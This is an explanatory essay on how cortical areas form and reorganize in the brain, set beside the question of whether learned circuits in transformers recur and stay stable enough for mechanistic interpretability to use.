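# Cortical development and the stability of learned specialization in neural networks

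## What circuit-level interpretability needs, and why cortex is a test case

Specialization means that one part of a brain or artificial neural network contributes much more to one kind of task than to others. The human cerebral cortex is the best-known example. In the fetus it starts out as a fairly uniform sheet of cells, and by adulthood it has separate areas for sight, touch, hearing, movement and other functions, arranged in much the same way in everyone. Artificial neural networks begin with random connection strengths and no specialized parts, and many develop them during training.

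Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network by finding its parts and working out what each one does. They call an explanation a circuit when it consists of a small set of parts and the connections between them. One reason for wanting circuits is safety. Someone who could read a model's circuits could check how it arrives at an answer instead of judging it by its answers alone. This works only if the network has such parts and they stay in place long enough for the findings to be useful. The cortex is a natural test case because it is also a learning system, and neuroscientists have spent more than a century studying how its specialized parts form and what happens to them after injury.

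### The cortex and its areas

The cortex is the outer layer of the brain's two hemispheres. In humans it is 2 to 4 millimeters thick, and its folds let about 0.12 square meters of surface per hemisphere fit inside the skull. It holds about 14 to 16 billion neurons, the cells that signal to one another through connections called synapses. Nine tenths of the cortex has six layers, each with its own mix of neurons and its own connections.

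The sheet is divided into cortical areas, patches that differ in cell make-up, connections and function. Primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, is one. The anatomist Korbinian Brodmann mapped 52 areas in the early twentieth century. In 2016 Glasser and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging to map 180 areas in each hemisphere, placing a border wherever thickness, connectivity, function or the amount of myelin (the fatty insulation around nerve fibers) changed sharply. Of those areas, 97 were new, according to *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*. *Myelin and Modeling* estimates that anatomists can distinguish perhaps 200 areas in every normal brain. The 2016 map is based on an average over 210 healthy young adults, so it shows the layout they share but not how much each person's brain differs from it.

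Signals from the eyes, ears and skin reach the cortex through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Guillamón-Vivancos, Aníbal-Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits*, describe it as a set of nuclei, or clusters of neurons. Some nuclei handle a single sense each and pass its signals to layer 4 of the matching sensory area. Visual cortex is visual at least partly because it receives signals from the eyes.

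Researchers have long disputed how much of an area's identity comes from that input. Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025) summarize the two positions in *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*. In the protomap hypothesis, chemical gradients in the embryo set up a map of areas in the cells that produce neurons, and those cells pass it on to the neurons. In the protocortex hypothesis, the neurons first form a uniform sheet, which outside influences, mainly nerve fibers arriving from the thalamus, later divide into areas. The cortex would resemble an untrained network much more closely if the protocortex hypothesis were right.

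### Inside a transformer

The artificial networks most relevant here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in one version of the language model Llama (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines. The numbers at a given layer and token position are called activations.

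Much later work on circuits relies on the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave of what happens in between. Each token position has a residual stream, which is simply the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output back in. Within a layer there are two kinds of component:

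- Attention heads work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. This is how "Colosseum" at the start of a sentence can affect which word comes at the end.
- The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, processes each position separately. It consists of simple units, also called neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions.

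After the last layer, a final step turns the stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model still common in this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

Nobody assigns jobs to these components. Before training, the weights (the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another) are random. Training on large amounts of text then adjusts them a little at a time to improve the network's predictions of the next token. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights, and two training runs of the same design can be identical except for the seed.

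In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) examine whether two such runs end up with the same attention heads, and explain why the runs are hard to compare. Swapping two units in a hidden layer and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect the fifth neuron in one run to correspond to the fifth neuron in another. Elhage and colleagues note that one can also rotate the residual stream, together with all the matrices that act on it, without changing what the model does. Anatomists can compare brains more easily because visual cortex is at the back of everyone's head, whereas the only comparable guide to position in a transformer is the order of its layers.

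### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Much of the present vocabulary of features and circuits comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the image-recognition network InceptionV1. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of neurons) that represents some property of the input. A feature can be a single neuron. The main example is a family of curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The evidence for these detectors is good. In one of several tests, the researchers set the weights by hand according to their understanding of the mechanism, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

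Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in the same network responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and trace them to superposition, in which a network fits more features into a layer than the layer has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this. It is a small auxiliary network that takes an activation vector h and computes a list of coefficients z, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as b + Dz, where D is a large learned dictionary of feature directions and b is a constant offset. Training minimizes the average of

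‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λΩ(z)

The left-hand term measures the error in the reconstructed activation, Ω(z) is a penalty that grows as more coefficients become active, and λ sets the balance between them. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that this formula rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction. Checking whether the dictionary contains the features the network actually uses requires separate tests. One concept can be split over several dictionary entries, and a narrow entry can absorb part of a broader one, so an inactive entry does not prove that the information is absent.

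Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. A curve detector, for example, has strong positive weights from simpler detectors in the previous layers, arranged along the shape of the curve, and detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. Research on language models usually works with larger units, whole attention heads and MLP blocks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as any small subset of a model's components and connections that, on its own, does a given task nearly as well as the whole model or at least keeps a large share of its performance. They acknowledge that this definition depends on the search method. More than one subgraph can also meet it.

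### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers find out what a part of a network does by interfering with it. In ablation, one of the blunter methods, they set the part's activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and see which abilities suffer. Like a brain lesion, ablation can disrupt several functions at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". As the model processes it, the activations encode that the text is English, that it concerns a particular landmark, and that it states a location. Ablation can disrupt any of these, and the drop in performance does not reveal which one mattered.

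Activation patching is more selective. The researcher replaces an activation with one saved from a different prompt, chosen so that the two prompts differ in a single respect. Lincroft and colleagues give a worked case:

1. Run the model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of". Left alone, it answers "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 overwrite one activation with the saved activation from the word "Tower". Let the later layers proceed as usual.

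The answer changes to "Paris", so the copied activation carries enough information about the landmark to cause the change. Pairing French and English prompts about the Eiffel Tower would have tested for information about language instead.

Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can do a job alone, knocking out one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests only for necessity will miss both. Restoring one head also changes nothing if the job takes both.

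This happens in real models. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. When researchers ablated a head that supplies the name, a "backup" head that is normally inactive on the task took over. Such compensation tends to be partial, about 70% of the lost effect in one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so the original head still looks important, but less important than it was. Patching can also overstate a component's role. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which a patch changed the model's answer by activating a dormant route, so a successful patch is not enough to prove that the model normally works that way.

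### The universality hypothesis

All of these methods examine one network at a time. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, one of three claims they labeled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and coarse detail on the other. Some of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual pictures of objects.

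The essay rightly calls this evidence "anecdotal", since it covers only a handful of simple visual features. The essay also leaves open whether those features are typical. Finding neurons in two networks that tend to fire together would not be enough to show that they detect the same feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs would also tend to fire together.

Olah and colleagues expected circuit research to survive if the universality hypothesis failed, but to become a different kind of research. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, they could imagine researchers compiling a single periodic table of visual features and consulting it for every model. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". They compared this to studying anatomy in a world where every species had an unrelated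 body plan.

Later papers have tried to sharpen the claim. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that two runs learn the same features only up to a rotation of the activations. *What, Where, and How* (2026) argues that the question "are circuits universal?" conflates which concepts get circuits, where in the network those circuits sit, and how they build up over the layers.

### Four questions about stability

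Calling specialization "stable" similarly conflates at least four questions that need separate answers, for both brains and networks.

**Does it recur in another individual or another training run?** This question has the largest practical consequences, because developers replace their models often and tracing a circuit is slow. If circuits recur, an inspector who has understood one model knows what to look for in the next. Otherwise, the inspector must start again with every new model. Bali and colleagues also caution that a circuit from a model trained on patient data should not be treated as an explanation of the disease unless it reappears when the model is retrained from other random starting points.

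**Does the circuit persist as the same network keeps learning?** Most language models go through several stages of training, and developers may fine-tune a finished model again for a new use. After an inspector approves a circuit, further training may move its function to another part of the network. The inspector's description would then no longer match the model in use.

**Does it survive damage?** In people, the damage comes from a stroke, an operation or the loss of a limb. In networks, researchers usually cause it deliberately through ablation, and the results can be distorted when other components compensate, as the backup heads do. Anyone hoping to remove a dangerous ability by deleting its circuit would also need to know whether other components can take over its function.

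Even in a single network with fixed weights, two different sets of components may each reproduce the same behavior, and Bayat Makou and colleagues warn against treating any one discovered circuit as the unique mechanism. An inspector who found a circuit that looked harmless would want to know whether another circuit explained the behavior equally well but looked less harmless. This also makes it harder to tell whether circuits recur across training runs, because when two runs yield different circuits, the difference may come from the search method rather than the networks.

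The answers about recurrence, persistence and damage may depend on the level of detail examined. Two brains can have the same map of areas without matching neuron for neuron. Similarly, two networks might process inputs the same way in their early layers but differ in what individual attention heads do.

The cortex gives reasons for both hope and pessimism about whether findings from one neural network will apply to others. A fairly uniform sheet of cells develops into the same areas in practically every person, which suggests that networks trained on similar tasks should also settle into a common set of parts. Researchers could then describe those parts once and recognize them in model after model. But cortex that normally serves one sense can come to respond to another when its usual input is missing. This suggests that a part's function depends on its inputs and history, so a circuit found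 in one network may be a poor guide to the next network, or even to the same one later.

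## How uniform the cortex is before areas form

Calling the early cortex a uniform sheet can mean three things: that every part builds the same local circuit, with the same kinds of cells connected in the same way; that its cells carry no information about their position in the sheet; or that any part can take on any function, given the right input. One of these claims can be true without the others. Two patches of cortex could build identical circuits and still carry different chemical labels that attract different nerve fibers, and a patch might later lose the label it started with.

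### A shared circuit with local differences

The evidence for a shared circuit is good, at least in outline. In *Do cortical areas emerge from a protocortex?* (1989), the neurobiologist Dennis O'Leary pointed out that each layer sends its output to the same kinds of target throughout the cortex. Layer 6 projects to the thalamus, layer 5 to other structures below the cortex, and layers 2 and 3 to other cortical areas. A line from the top of the cortex to the bottom also crosses about the same number of neurons in most areas. Primary visual cortex is an exception. In macaque monkeys, the line crosses more than twice as many neurons there as in other primary sensory areas.

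Researchers can now compare cortical areas by the genes their cells use. *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) measured the activity of 104 genes in 10.3 million cells from nine mouse hemispheres and sorted the neurons into types. Even the finest types of excitatory neuron typically occurred in six to twelve areas, and none was exclusive to one area. Areas differed in their mix of types, which often changed abruptly at or near a known border. A classifier given only this mix could identify the area that a small block of cortex came from 69% of the time, compared with 8% for shuffled data.

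Neurons of the same type also differ slightly between regions of the cortex. The 2026 atlas *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality* covers nine regions of the human cortex. In its data, the machinery neurons use to regulate calcium varies from front to back, and some subunits of several receptor families differ between sensory regions and regions that combine the senses.

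The general plan of the cortex repeats across areas, but the proportions and some components vary. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from mature brains, so it doesn't show whether the variations were there from the start.

### Protomap and protocortex

In 1988, Pasko Rakic proposed the protomap model, in which the cells that produce neurons already carry the map of areas. These cells lie in the ventricular zone, which lines the fluid-filled cavity inside the embryonic brain. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori (2003) explain in *Generating the Cerebral Cortical Area Map* that the map keeps its layout in this model because young neurons migrate straight outward.

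O'Leary proposed the protocortex a year later. He expected some regional differences in the cortical sheet to exist from the time the neurons form. But he argued that many of the features that define an area appear only long afterward and can still be changed by outside influences.

Some of his best evidence came from the fibers that leave the cortex. In newborn rats, layer 5 neurons all over the cortex send an axon (the long fiber that carries a neuron's output) toward the spinal cord. In adults, only the sensorimotor areas still have these axons, because neurons elsewhere withdraw them. Transplants showed that a neuron's location determines whether it keeps the axon. When researchers moved fetal visual cortex into the motor region of a newborn rat, the transplanted neurons kept their spinal axons permanently. Motor cortex moved to the visual region grew spinal axons and then lost them,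 but kept a connection to the superior colliculus, a normal target of visual cortex.

Evidence from the touch cortex of rodents supports the same conclusion. Its layer 4 contains barrels, clusters of neurons that each correspond to one whisker. Mice bred to have extra whiskers develop extra barrels if enough sensory axons supply the extra whiskers. Visual cortex transplanted into this region can also form barrel-like clusters once thalamic axons grow into it.

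In one case O'Leary cited, researchers removed the eyes of macaque fetuses midway through gestation. The thalamic nucleus that supplies primary visual cortex lost about half its neurons, and primary visual cortex shrank to match, although its layers had their normal thickness. O'Leary argued that the missing part had developed the appearance and connections of the neighboring secondary visual area rather than dying.

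These experiments are persuasive evidence that a patch of cortex can develop the features of another area, but much weaker evidence that it lacks positional information to begin with. A patch could start out with instructions to become visual cortex and still develop as another area after a transplant. O'Leary recognized this problem and concluded only that area features are "not irreversibly predetermined".

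Later findings supported some form of protomap. One argument for the protocortex had been that related cells scatter sideways across the developing cortex, which would scramble any map they carried. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori explain that the cells that move sideways in rodents turned out to be mostly or entirely inhibitory neurons from outside the cortex. The excitatory neurons migrate straight outward.

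Patterns of gene activity that foreshadow the area borders still appear in mice lacking the gene *Gbx2*, even though thalamic axons fail to reach the cortex normally. Pieces of embryonic cortex kept in isolation also switch on regional genes in the right places. The young cortex therefore contains positional information, unlike an untrained transformer. But Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues note that the *Gbx2* mutants die around birth, before most of the mature differences develop, so they cannot show whether proper areas would have followed.

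### How gradients can place a border

By 2005 researchers knew enough about these early patterns to describe a sequence. The account by Sur and Rubenstein, in *Patterning and Plasticity of the Cerebral Cortex*, has roughly four steps:

1. Small groups of cells at the edges of the sheet, called signaling centers, release proteins. The center at the front releases FGF8 and its relatives, and centers along the midline release proteins of the BMP and Wnt families.
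2. These signals set the levels of transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. FGF8 lowers the levels of Emx2 and COUP-TFI, for example, so both are scarcer at the front than at the back. Pax6 runs largely in the opposite direction to Emx2.
3. The levels of these factors at each point give the neurons there a provisional regional identity. Neurons in different regions then make different surface molecules, some of which guide growing axons.
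4. Axons from the thalamus arrive. Cues along their route determine roughly where they enter the cortex, and electrical activity later refines their connections.

Later work added Sp8, a factor most plentiful toward the front, to the same group.

A simple calculation shows how smooth gradients could produce a border. It is an illustration and does not use measured concentrations. Let x be the position along the sheet, from 0 at the front to 1 at the back. Signal A, which promotes a front area, has strength 1 − x. Signal B, which promotes a back area, has strength kx, where k is a constant. If every cell adopts the identity promoted by the stronger signal, the border lies where the two are equal:

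1 − x = kx, so x = 1/(1 + k)

With k = 1, the border is at 1/2. Doubling B (k = 2) moves it forward to 1/3, so the back area grows from half of the sheet to two thirds.

Real mice broadly follow this pattern, with Emx2 acting as B. Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues report that in mice without Emx2, areas toward the front and side expand while those toward the back and midline shrink. Mice without Pax6 show the opposite. Sur and Rubenstein report that even modest changes in the amount of Emx2 alter the relative sizes of areas.

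The calculation matches the mutants only partly. If Emx2 were the only factor in B, removing it would make k zero and push the border to the back edge, so the back area would vanish. In the mutants the back area only shrinks, presumably because other factors such as COUP-TFI also promote the back areas. COUP-TFI is hard to study with mutants because the thalamus also uses it, so a mutation can disturb both the thalamus and the cortex. The calculation also assumes, without explaining why, that each cell takes on exactly one of two identities. Sur and Rubenstein considered it a critical unanswered question how real gradients produce abrupt changes between areas.

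FGF8 provides an even better test, because researchers can add a new source of it. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori used electric pulses to insert genes into the cortex of mouse embryos:

- Extra FGF8 at the front enlarged the front areas and pushed the others backward.
- A decoy receptor that soaks up FGF8 moved the borders forward.
- A new source of FGF8 at the back produced a second set of whisker barrels. In several animals it was a separate field that appeared to be a mirror image of the original.

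We would expect a mirror image if the level of a signal determines which area forms at each position. Suppose, for illustration, that touch cortex forms wherever A is 1/2. With one source at the front, this happens only at x = 1/2. With equal sources at both ends and A = |1 − 2x|, it happens at both x = 1/4 and x = 3/4. Toward the back, the signal falls at the first point and rises at the second, so the two touch areas would be mirror images. Because the researchers changed the cortex and left the thalamus alone, the mirror image they found is strong evidence that the cortex helps to determine where its areas form.

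Gene patterns in the cortex and the axons that reach it from the thalamus can shift independently. In mice with 80% less FGF8 activity, the cortical gene patterns shift forward, yet at birth the thalamic axons are in nearly their normal places. In mice lacking *Ebf1*, or both *Dlx1* and *Dlx2*, the axons shift while the cortical gene patterns stay normal. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori suggest that cues outside the cortex guide the axons at first and that cues within it take over later. The thalamus and cortex would then develop their patterns separately and align them afterward.

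### What input from the thalamus adds

Thalamic axons seem to matter most for the finer distinctions, especially between a primary sensory area and its neighbors. Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers destroyed the thalamic nucleus that normally supplies primary touch cortex. Axons from another touch nucleus took over the vacant connections in layer 4, and the neurons there then changed their gene activity and responses to suit the new input.

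Electrical activity affects the size of areas too. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity travel through the thalamus, and more frequent waves in a sensory nucleus enlarge the cortical area it supplies. Early activity also helps separate the senses. In mouse embryos, touching the skin activates touch cortex and also, through the superior colliculus and visual thalamus, the future visual cortex. Once spontaneous waves from the retina arrive, touch activates only touch cortex. Blocking these retinal waves disrupts the timing of the separation.

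Chen and colleagues examined how much of an area's cellular identity depends on signals from the sense organs. They removed both eyes from four mice on the first day after birth and compared their brains at four weeks with those of four sighted littermates. The local mix of cell types changed, most of all in primary visual cortex, where 16 types became more or less common. No new types appeared, and no existing type became much rarer or more common across the whole cortex. A classifier could tell the primary visual cortex of eyeless mice from that of sighted mice with a score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In most other areas it did no better than chance.

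The altered tissue had become more like nearby areas but was still recognizable as primary visual cortex. It matched the same area in sighted mice about as well as the controls did (0.98 in the eyeless mice and 0.97 in the controls). The change extended across the whole area, and the resemblance to one neighbor increased most near the center, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the area's composition had changed but its borders had not moved. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Chou and colleagues, in which genetically removing the thalamic axons abolished the distinction between primary and secondary visual areas. They think the physical connection from the thalamus is necessary to define primary visual cortex, and activity from the eyes then sharpens it. Chen and colleagues' experiment probably understates the effect of that activity, because the eyes were intact until birth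 and retinal waves begin before then.

A second analysis of the same mice seems to conflict with the first about the borders. In *Tissueformer*, Benjamin and Zador (2026) trained a neural network on the four sighted brains to identify an area from the gene activity of a small column of cells, then used it to map the eyeless brains. It assigned an average of 7.1 square millimeters to primary visual cortex, about a fifth less than the 9.0 in the sighted mice (p = 0.01, with four pairs of littermates).

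This doesn't necessarily mean that the border moved. The network labels each column according to what it resembles, so if visual tissue becomes more like the tissue around it, some columns will be labeled as a neighboring area even if their position and the axons they receive haven't changed. But real shrinkage is also quite plausible. Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues cite several studies in which early blindness reduced the size of both primary visual cortex and the thalamic nucleus that supplies it. Tracing where the visual axons end in these mice would help determine whether the border moved.

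### A sharp border in the human fetus

The mouse experiments manipulate development directly, but human visual cortex develops on a different schedule. Qian and colleagues mapped gene activity in more than 18 million cells of human fetal cortex, from ten individuals between 15 and 34 weeks of gestation. They found gradual changes across most of the cortex. In the middle of gestation, 22 of 49 fine subtypes of excitatory neuron became steadily more common toward either the front or the back of the cortex.

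At 18 weeks, primary and secondary visual cortex (V1 and V2) differed only modestly in their mix of neurons. By 20 weeks, a sharp border separated them in every cortical layer, although they still looked the same under an ordinary microscope. Some neuron subtypes occurred only in V1, whereas those typical of V2 were also common elsewhere.

Qian and colleagues found this border in neurons that had reached their final positions but not in the dividing or migrating cells beneath them. They still found no border in these deeper zones when they checked all genes rather than the few hundred in the main analysis. This fits poorly with a strict protomap, in which the dividing cells should already differ across the border.

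Thalamic axons are the obvious candidate cause of the border between V1 and V2. They reach the human cortex at around 12 to 14 weeks, and by 20 weeks layer 4 of V1 has more synapses than layer 4 of V2. But this evidence is limited to timing and location, since nobody can remove the axons from a human fetus to see whether the border still forms. Mice cannot fully substitute for humans here, because Qian and colleagues found a similar early border in macaques but not in mice or ferrets.

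### Two competing programs

Most of this work concerns sensory areas, but much of the human cortex is association cortex, which combines information from different sources and supports abilities such as abstract thought. In July 2026, Nenad Sestan's group at Yale published a study in *Nature* that offers a possible explanation of how the cortex divides into association and sensorimotor areas. Barker (2026) reports in *Cortical territories compete in developmental space race* that the group compared gene activity in several species and identified two opposing genetic programs. One starts near the frontal and temporal ends of the developing cortex, spreads inward and promotes association cortex. Sensory input from the thalamus then triggers the other, which suppresses the association program in certain places and leaves islands of sensorimotor cortex.

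If this is right, cortex that lacks sensory input should become association cortex, and mice provide some support. In mice without the genes *SATB2* or *ZBTB18*, sensorimotor areas shrink and association cortex expands. Paxinos and Kassem (2026) say in their commentary on the preprint, *Two gradients, one cortex*, that deleting either gene also eliminates the projections from thalamus to cortex, which they take as a demonstration that thalamic input induces the sensorimotor program. These mice alone cannot show that, because both genes act in the cortex and their loss could change cortical neurons directly. Better evidence comes from other mice, which lack the structures that connect the thalamus to sensorimotor cortex and show a similar expansion of association cortex.

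Opossums have no primary motor cortex, and Sestan's group found association cortex in its place. Sestan regards this as the key experiment because it tests the idea in an unaltered animal. The finding fits the model well, but opossums differ from mice and primates in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the results from mice with missing connections.

The group also found a mechanism that may keep the territories apart. In primates, sensorimotor cortex is rich in a guidance protein called SEMA7A, and association cortex is rich in another called PLXNC1. Mouse neurons from the two territories repelled each other in a dish, but not when the cells came from animals lacking either protein. Such repulsion might help answer Sur and Rubenstein's question about how gradual differences become abrupt ones.

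Zoltán Molnár, a developmental neuroscientist at Oxford who was not involved, told Barker that the model is incomplete without an account of the thalamus, whose own development probably influences the balance between the territories. This gap is serious because, if thalamic input creates the sensorimotor islands, then the number, timing and destinations of the thalamic axons largely determine the map and also need explaining. Paxinos and Kassem do mention the preprint's point that primates produce the relevant thalamic neurons later than rodents do, which may give association cortex more time to spread. Sestan's group has no plans to add the thalamus to the model, but found that the same two proteins also mark different parts of the thalamus.

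### An early bias that input sharpens

Current accounts combine the protomap and the protocortex. Early gradients bias a region toward certain identities, and input then sharpens the differences between neighboring areas. According to Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues, genes active within the cortex set its broad subdivisions, and thalamic axons control the finer distinctions between areas that serve the same sense. Qian and colleagues likewise attribute the gradual front-to-back changes to early patterning of the dividing cells, and suspect that thalamic axons help create the sharp edge of V1.

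On this view, cortex without its usual input develops a default identity. In rodents, visual cortex deprived of its normal input becomes more like secondary visual areas, and in the Sestan group's model the default is association cortex. That counts against the idea that every part of the cortical sheet has equal potential. When Chen and colleagues removed the eyes of newborn mice, the three visual areas they examined most closely shifted only toward neighbors within the group of visual and auditory areas. But removing input shows only what cortex becomes without it. Redirecting another sense into an area, as researchers have done by sending visual signals to the auditory cortex of ferrets, tests more directly what that area could become.

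## Whether a cortical area can take on a different function

When a patch of cortex starts responding to something new, it may have acquired a new function, or it may be performing its old function on different input. Researchers who agree on the measurements often disagree about which has happened.

In *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017), Marina Bedny argued that the developing cortex is pluripotent, meaning that an immature area can take on any of a wide range of unrelated cognitive functions. Seeing a shape and parsing a sentence would count as unrelated, but seeing a shape and feeling it would not.

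Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, deny that the cortex is pluripotent at any age. They reserve the word reorganization for changes that meet three criteria:

1. The area receives an input it did not have before (or, in motor cortex, sends a new output).
2. It performs a computation that the same area does not perform in a typical brain.
3. The new input and the new computation matter for behavior.

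Anything less is ordinary plasticity, in which existing connections become stronger or weaker. They conclude that reorganization in this strict sense does not exist.

An experiment on kittens shows what the first criterion excludes. In the early 1960s Wiesel and Hubel closed one eye of newborn kittens for several months. Afterward, nearly all the neurons they recorded in primary visual cortex (V1) responded only to the other eye. In a normal cat, most of these neurons respond at least a little to both eyes, so the open eye's signals were already present, although textbooks often describe the result as that eye taking over vacant cortex. Makin and Krakauer attribute this description partly to the way researchers draw maps. If each spot gets the color of whichever eye drives it more strongly, a neuron with a slight preference appears to respond to one eye alone, and a shift in strength looks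 like one eye taking over cortex from the other.

### Ferrets with visual input to auditory cortex

The best candidate for real reorganization comes from surgery that redirects axons from the retina. The method began with newborn hamsters, according to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*. Damaging the superior colliculus, a main target of the retina, made retinal axons grow into unusual parts of the brain. Researchers then found that if they also cut the normal input to the auditory or touch thalamus, they could steer the axons there.

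In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on ferrets one day after birth, destroying the superior colliculus and cutting off the auditory thalamus from its usual signals. Retinal axons then grew into the auditory thalamus, which still sent axons to primary auditory cortex (A1). A1 therefore developed with visual signals arriving over its normal connections.

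Once the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them striped patterns at different angles and imaged the surface of the cortex. In normal V1, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle. Neurons with the same preferred angle are grouped in patches, and the patches meet at points called pinwheels, around which the preferred angle rotates. Rewired A1 also had patches and pinwheels. The researchers also injected a tracer to follow the sideways connections between neurons.

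| | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning to edge angle | Sharp | Equally sharp | No visual response |
| Pinwheels per square millimeter | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Patches of connected neurons per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Direction in which connections spread furthest | Middle to side | Middle to side | Front to back |

The imaging covered only four rewired ferrets and three normal ones, but recordings from single neurons confirmed the similar tuning. The map in A1 was coarser than a normal visual map, with larger and less regular patches. Sur and Rubenstein add that the sideways connections kept traces of the normal auditory pattern.

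Rewired A1 and V1 received different signals, because most of the retinal cells that supply rewired A1 belong to a different class from those that supply V1. Sharma and colleagues found the resemblance between the two areas remarkable for that reason. The difference in input also makes the remaining differences hard to interpret, since the coarser map in rewired A1 could come from either its original wiring or the signals it received.

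A map in the cortex does not show that the animal uses it. In a companion experiment described by Makin and Krakauer, von Melchner and colleagues rewired one hemisphere of ferrets' brains and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still recognized lights as lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual thalamus on the rewired side. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets' ability to detect lights on the affected side of space collapsed, but they could still detect sounds. Rewired ferrets could also tell finer stripes from coarser ones through the new pathway, though with lower acuity than in normal vision.

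Both sides of the debate cite these animals. Sur and Rubenstein conclude from them that a cortical region's function depends on its inputs. Makin and Krakauer grant that the input was new and that the orientation map was a new response. They doubt that the animals meet the third criterion, because an animal can notice a light without perceiving the angle of an edge. They think A1 could process vision only because its circuits already resembled those of V1. Von Melchner and colleagues had similarly suggested that primary sensory areas perform much the same operations whichever sense supplies the signals.

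The objection about behavior is fair, though telling stripes apart takes more than noticing a light. The appeal to similar operations is riskier, because if detecting any signal counts as the same computation, hardly any change in a sensory area could count as new. But the ferret results give little support to pluripotency either, since one sense replaced another in an area that already served a sense. Makin and Krakauer raise the still open question of whether the same surgery would have worked if it had sent visual signals to prefrontal cortex, which lacks the circuit layout that sensory areas share.

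A more modest experiment could settle the dispute about the ferrets. Researchers could train them to distinguish edges by angle, using only the rewired pathway, and then silence A1. If the ferrets lost this particular ability, they would satisfy all three criteria. If they kept it, the map in A1 would look like a by-product of the input.

On the existing evidence, input determined which sense A1 served, how its neurons were tuned and, in part, their horizontal connections. Prior wiring supplied the route from the thalamus and the basic circuit, and determined what the signals could affect downstream. Sur and Rubenstein describe mice with visual input to the auditory thalamus, which connects directly to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. These mice learned to fear a light about as quickly as normal mice learn to fear a sound, and much faster than normal mice learn to fear a light.

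### The visual cortex of people born blind

In people born blind, the visual cortex lacks its usual input, so any other function it takes on must depend on connections that the brain already has or forms without surgery.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, review experiments in which the visual cortex of blind people responds to touch and sound, and also to language, mathematics and memory tasks. Its response to speech is stronger when the words have meaning and when the grammar is more complex. Blind people with stronger responses also tend to do better on tasks involving grammar. These findings led Bedny to the idea of pluripotency. She reasoned that without signals from the eyes, signals from higher cognitive networks come to dominate the visual cortex during development, and it takes on similar functions.

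Saccone, Tian and Bedny developed the case in 2024. The entry on neuroplasticity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites them for the view that visual cortex changes its function entirely, from low-level vision to language. Their version, as Xiao and colleagues summarize it, is more constrained than the word pluripotent suggests. Existing long-range connections limit what the visual cortex can become, while experience and the demands of life without sight shape the outcome. (Xiao and Tian have both published with Bedny, so the review is not a neutral summary of the debate, but it treats the objections seriously.)

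Makin and Krakauer think blindness strengthens capacities that sighted people also have. They point out that in blind people, the clearest responses to touch and sound are in higher visual areas rather than V1, and that many of these areas respond to several senses in sighted people too. The areas also seem to keep their specialties. An area that responds most strongly to images of bodies in sighted people responds most strongly to body shapes when blind people explore objects by touch. When blind people hear sounds associated with different kinds of objects, the pattern of similarities among the responses resembles the one that pictures produce in sighted people.

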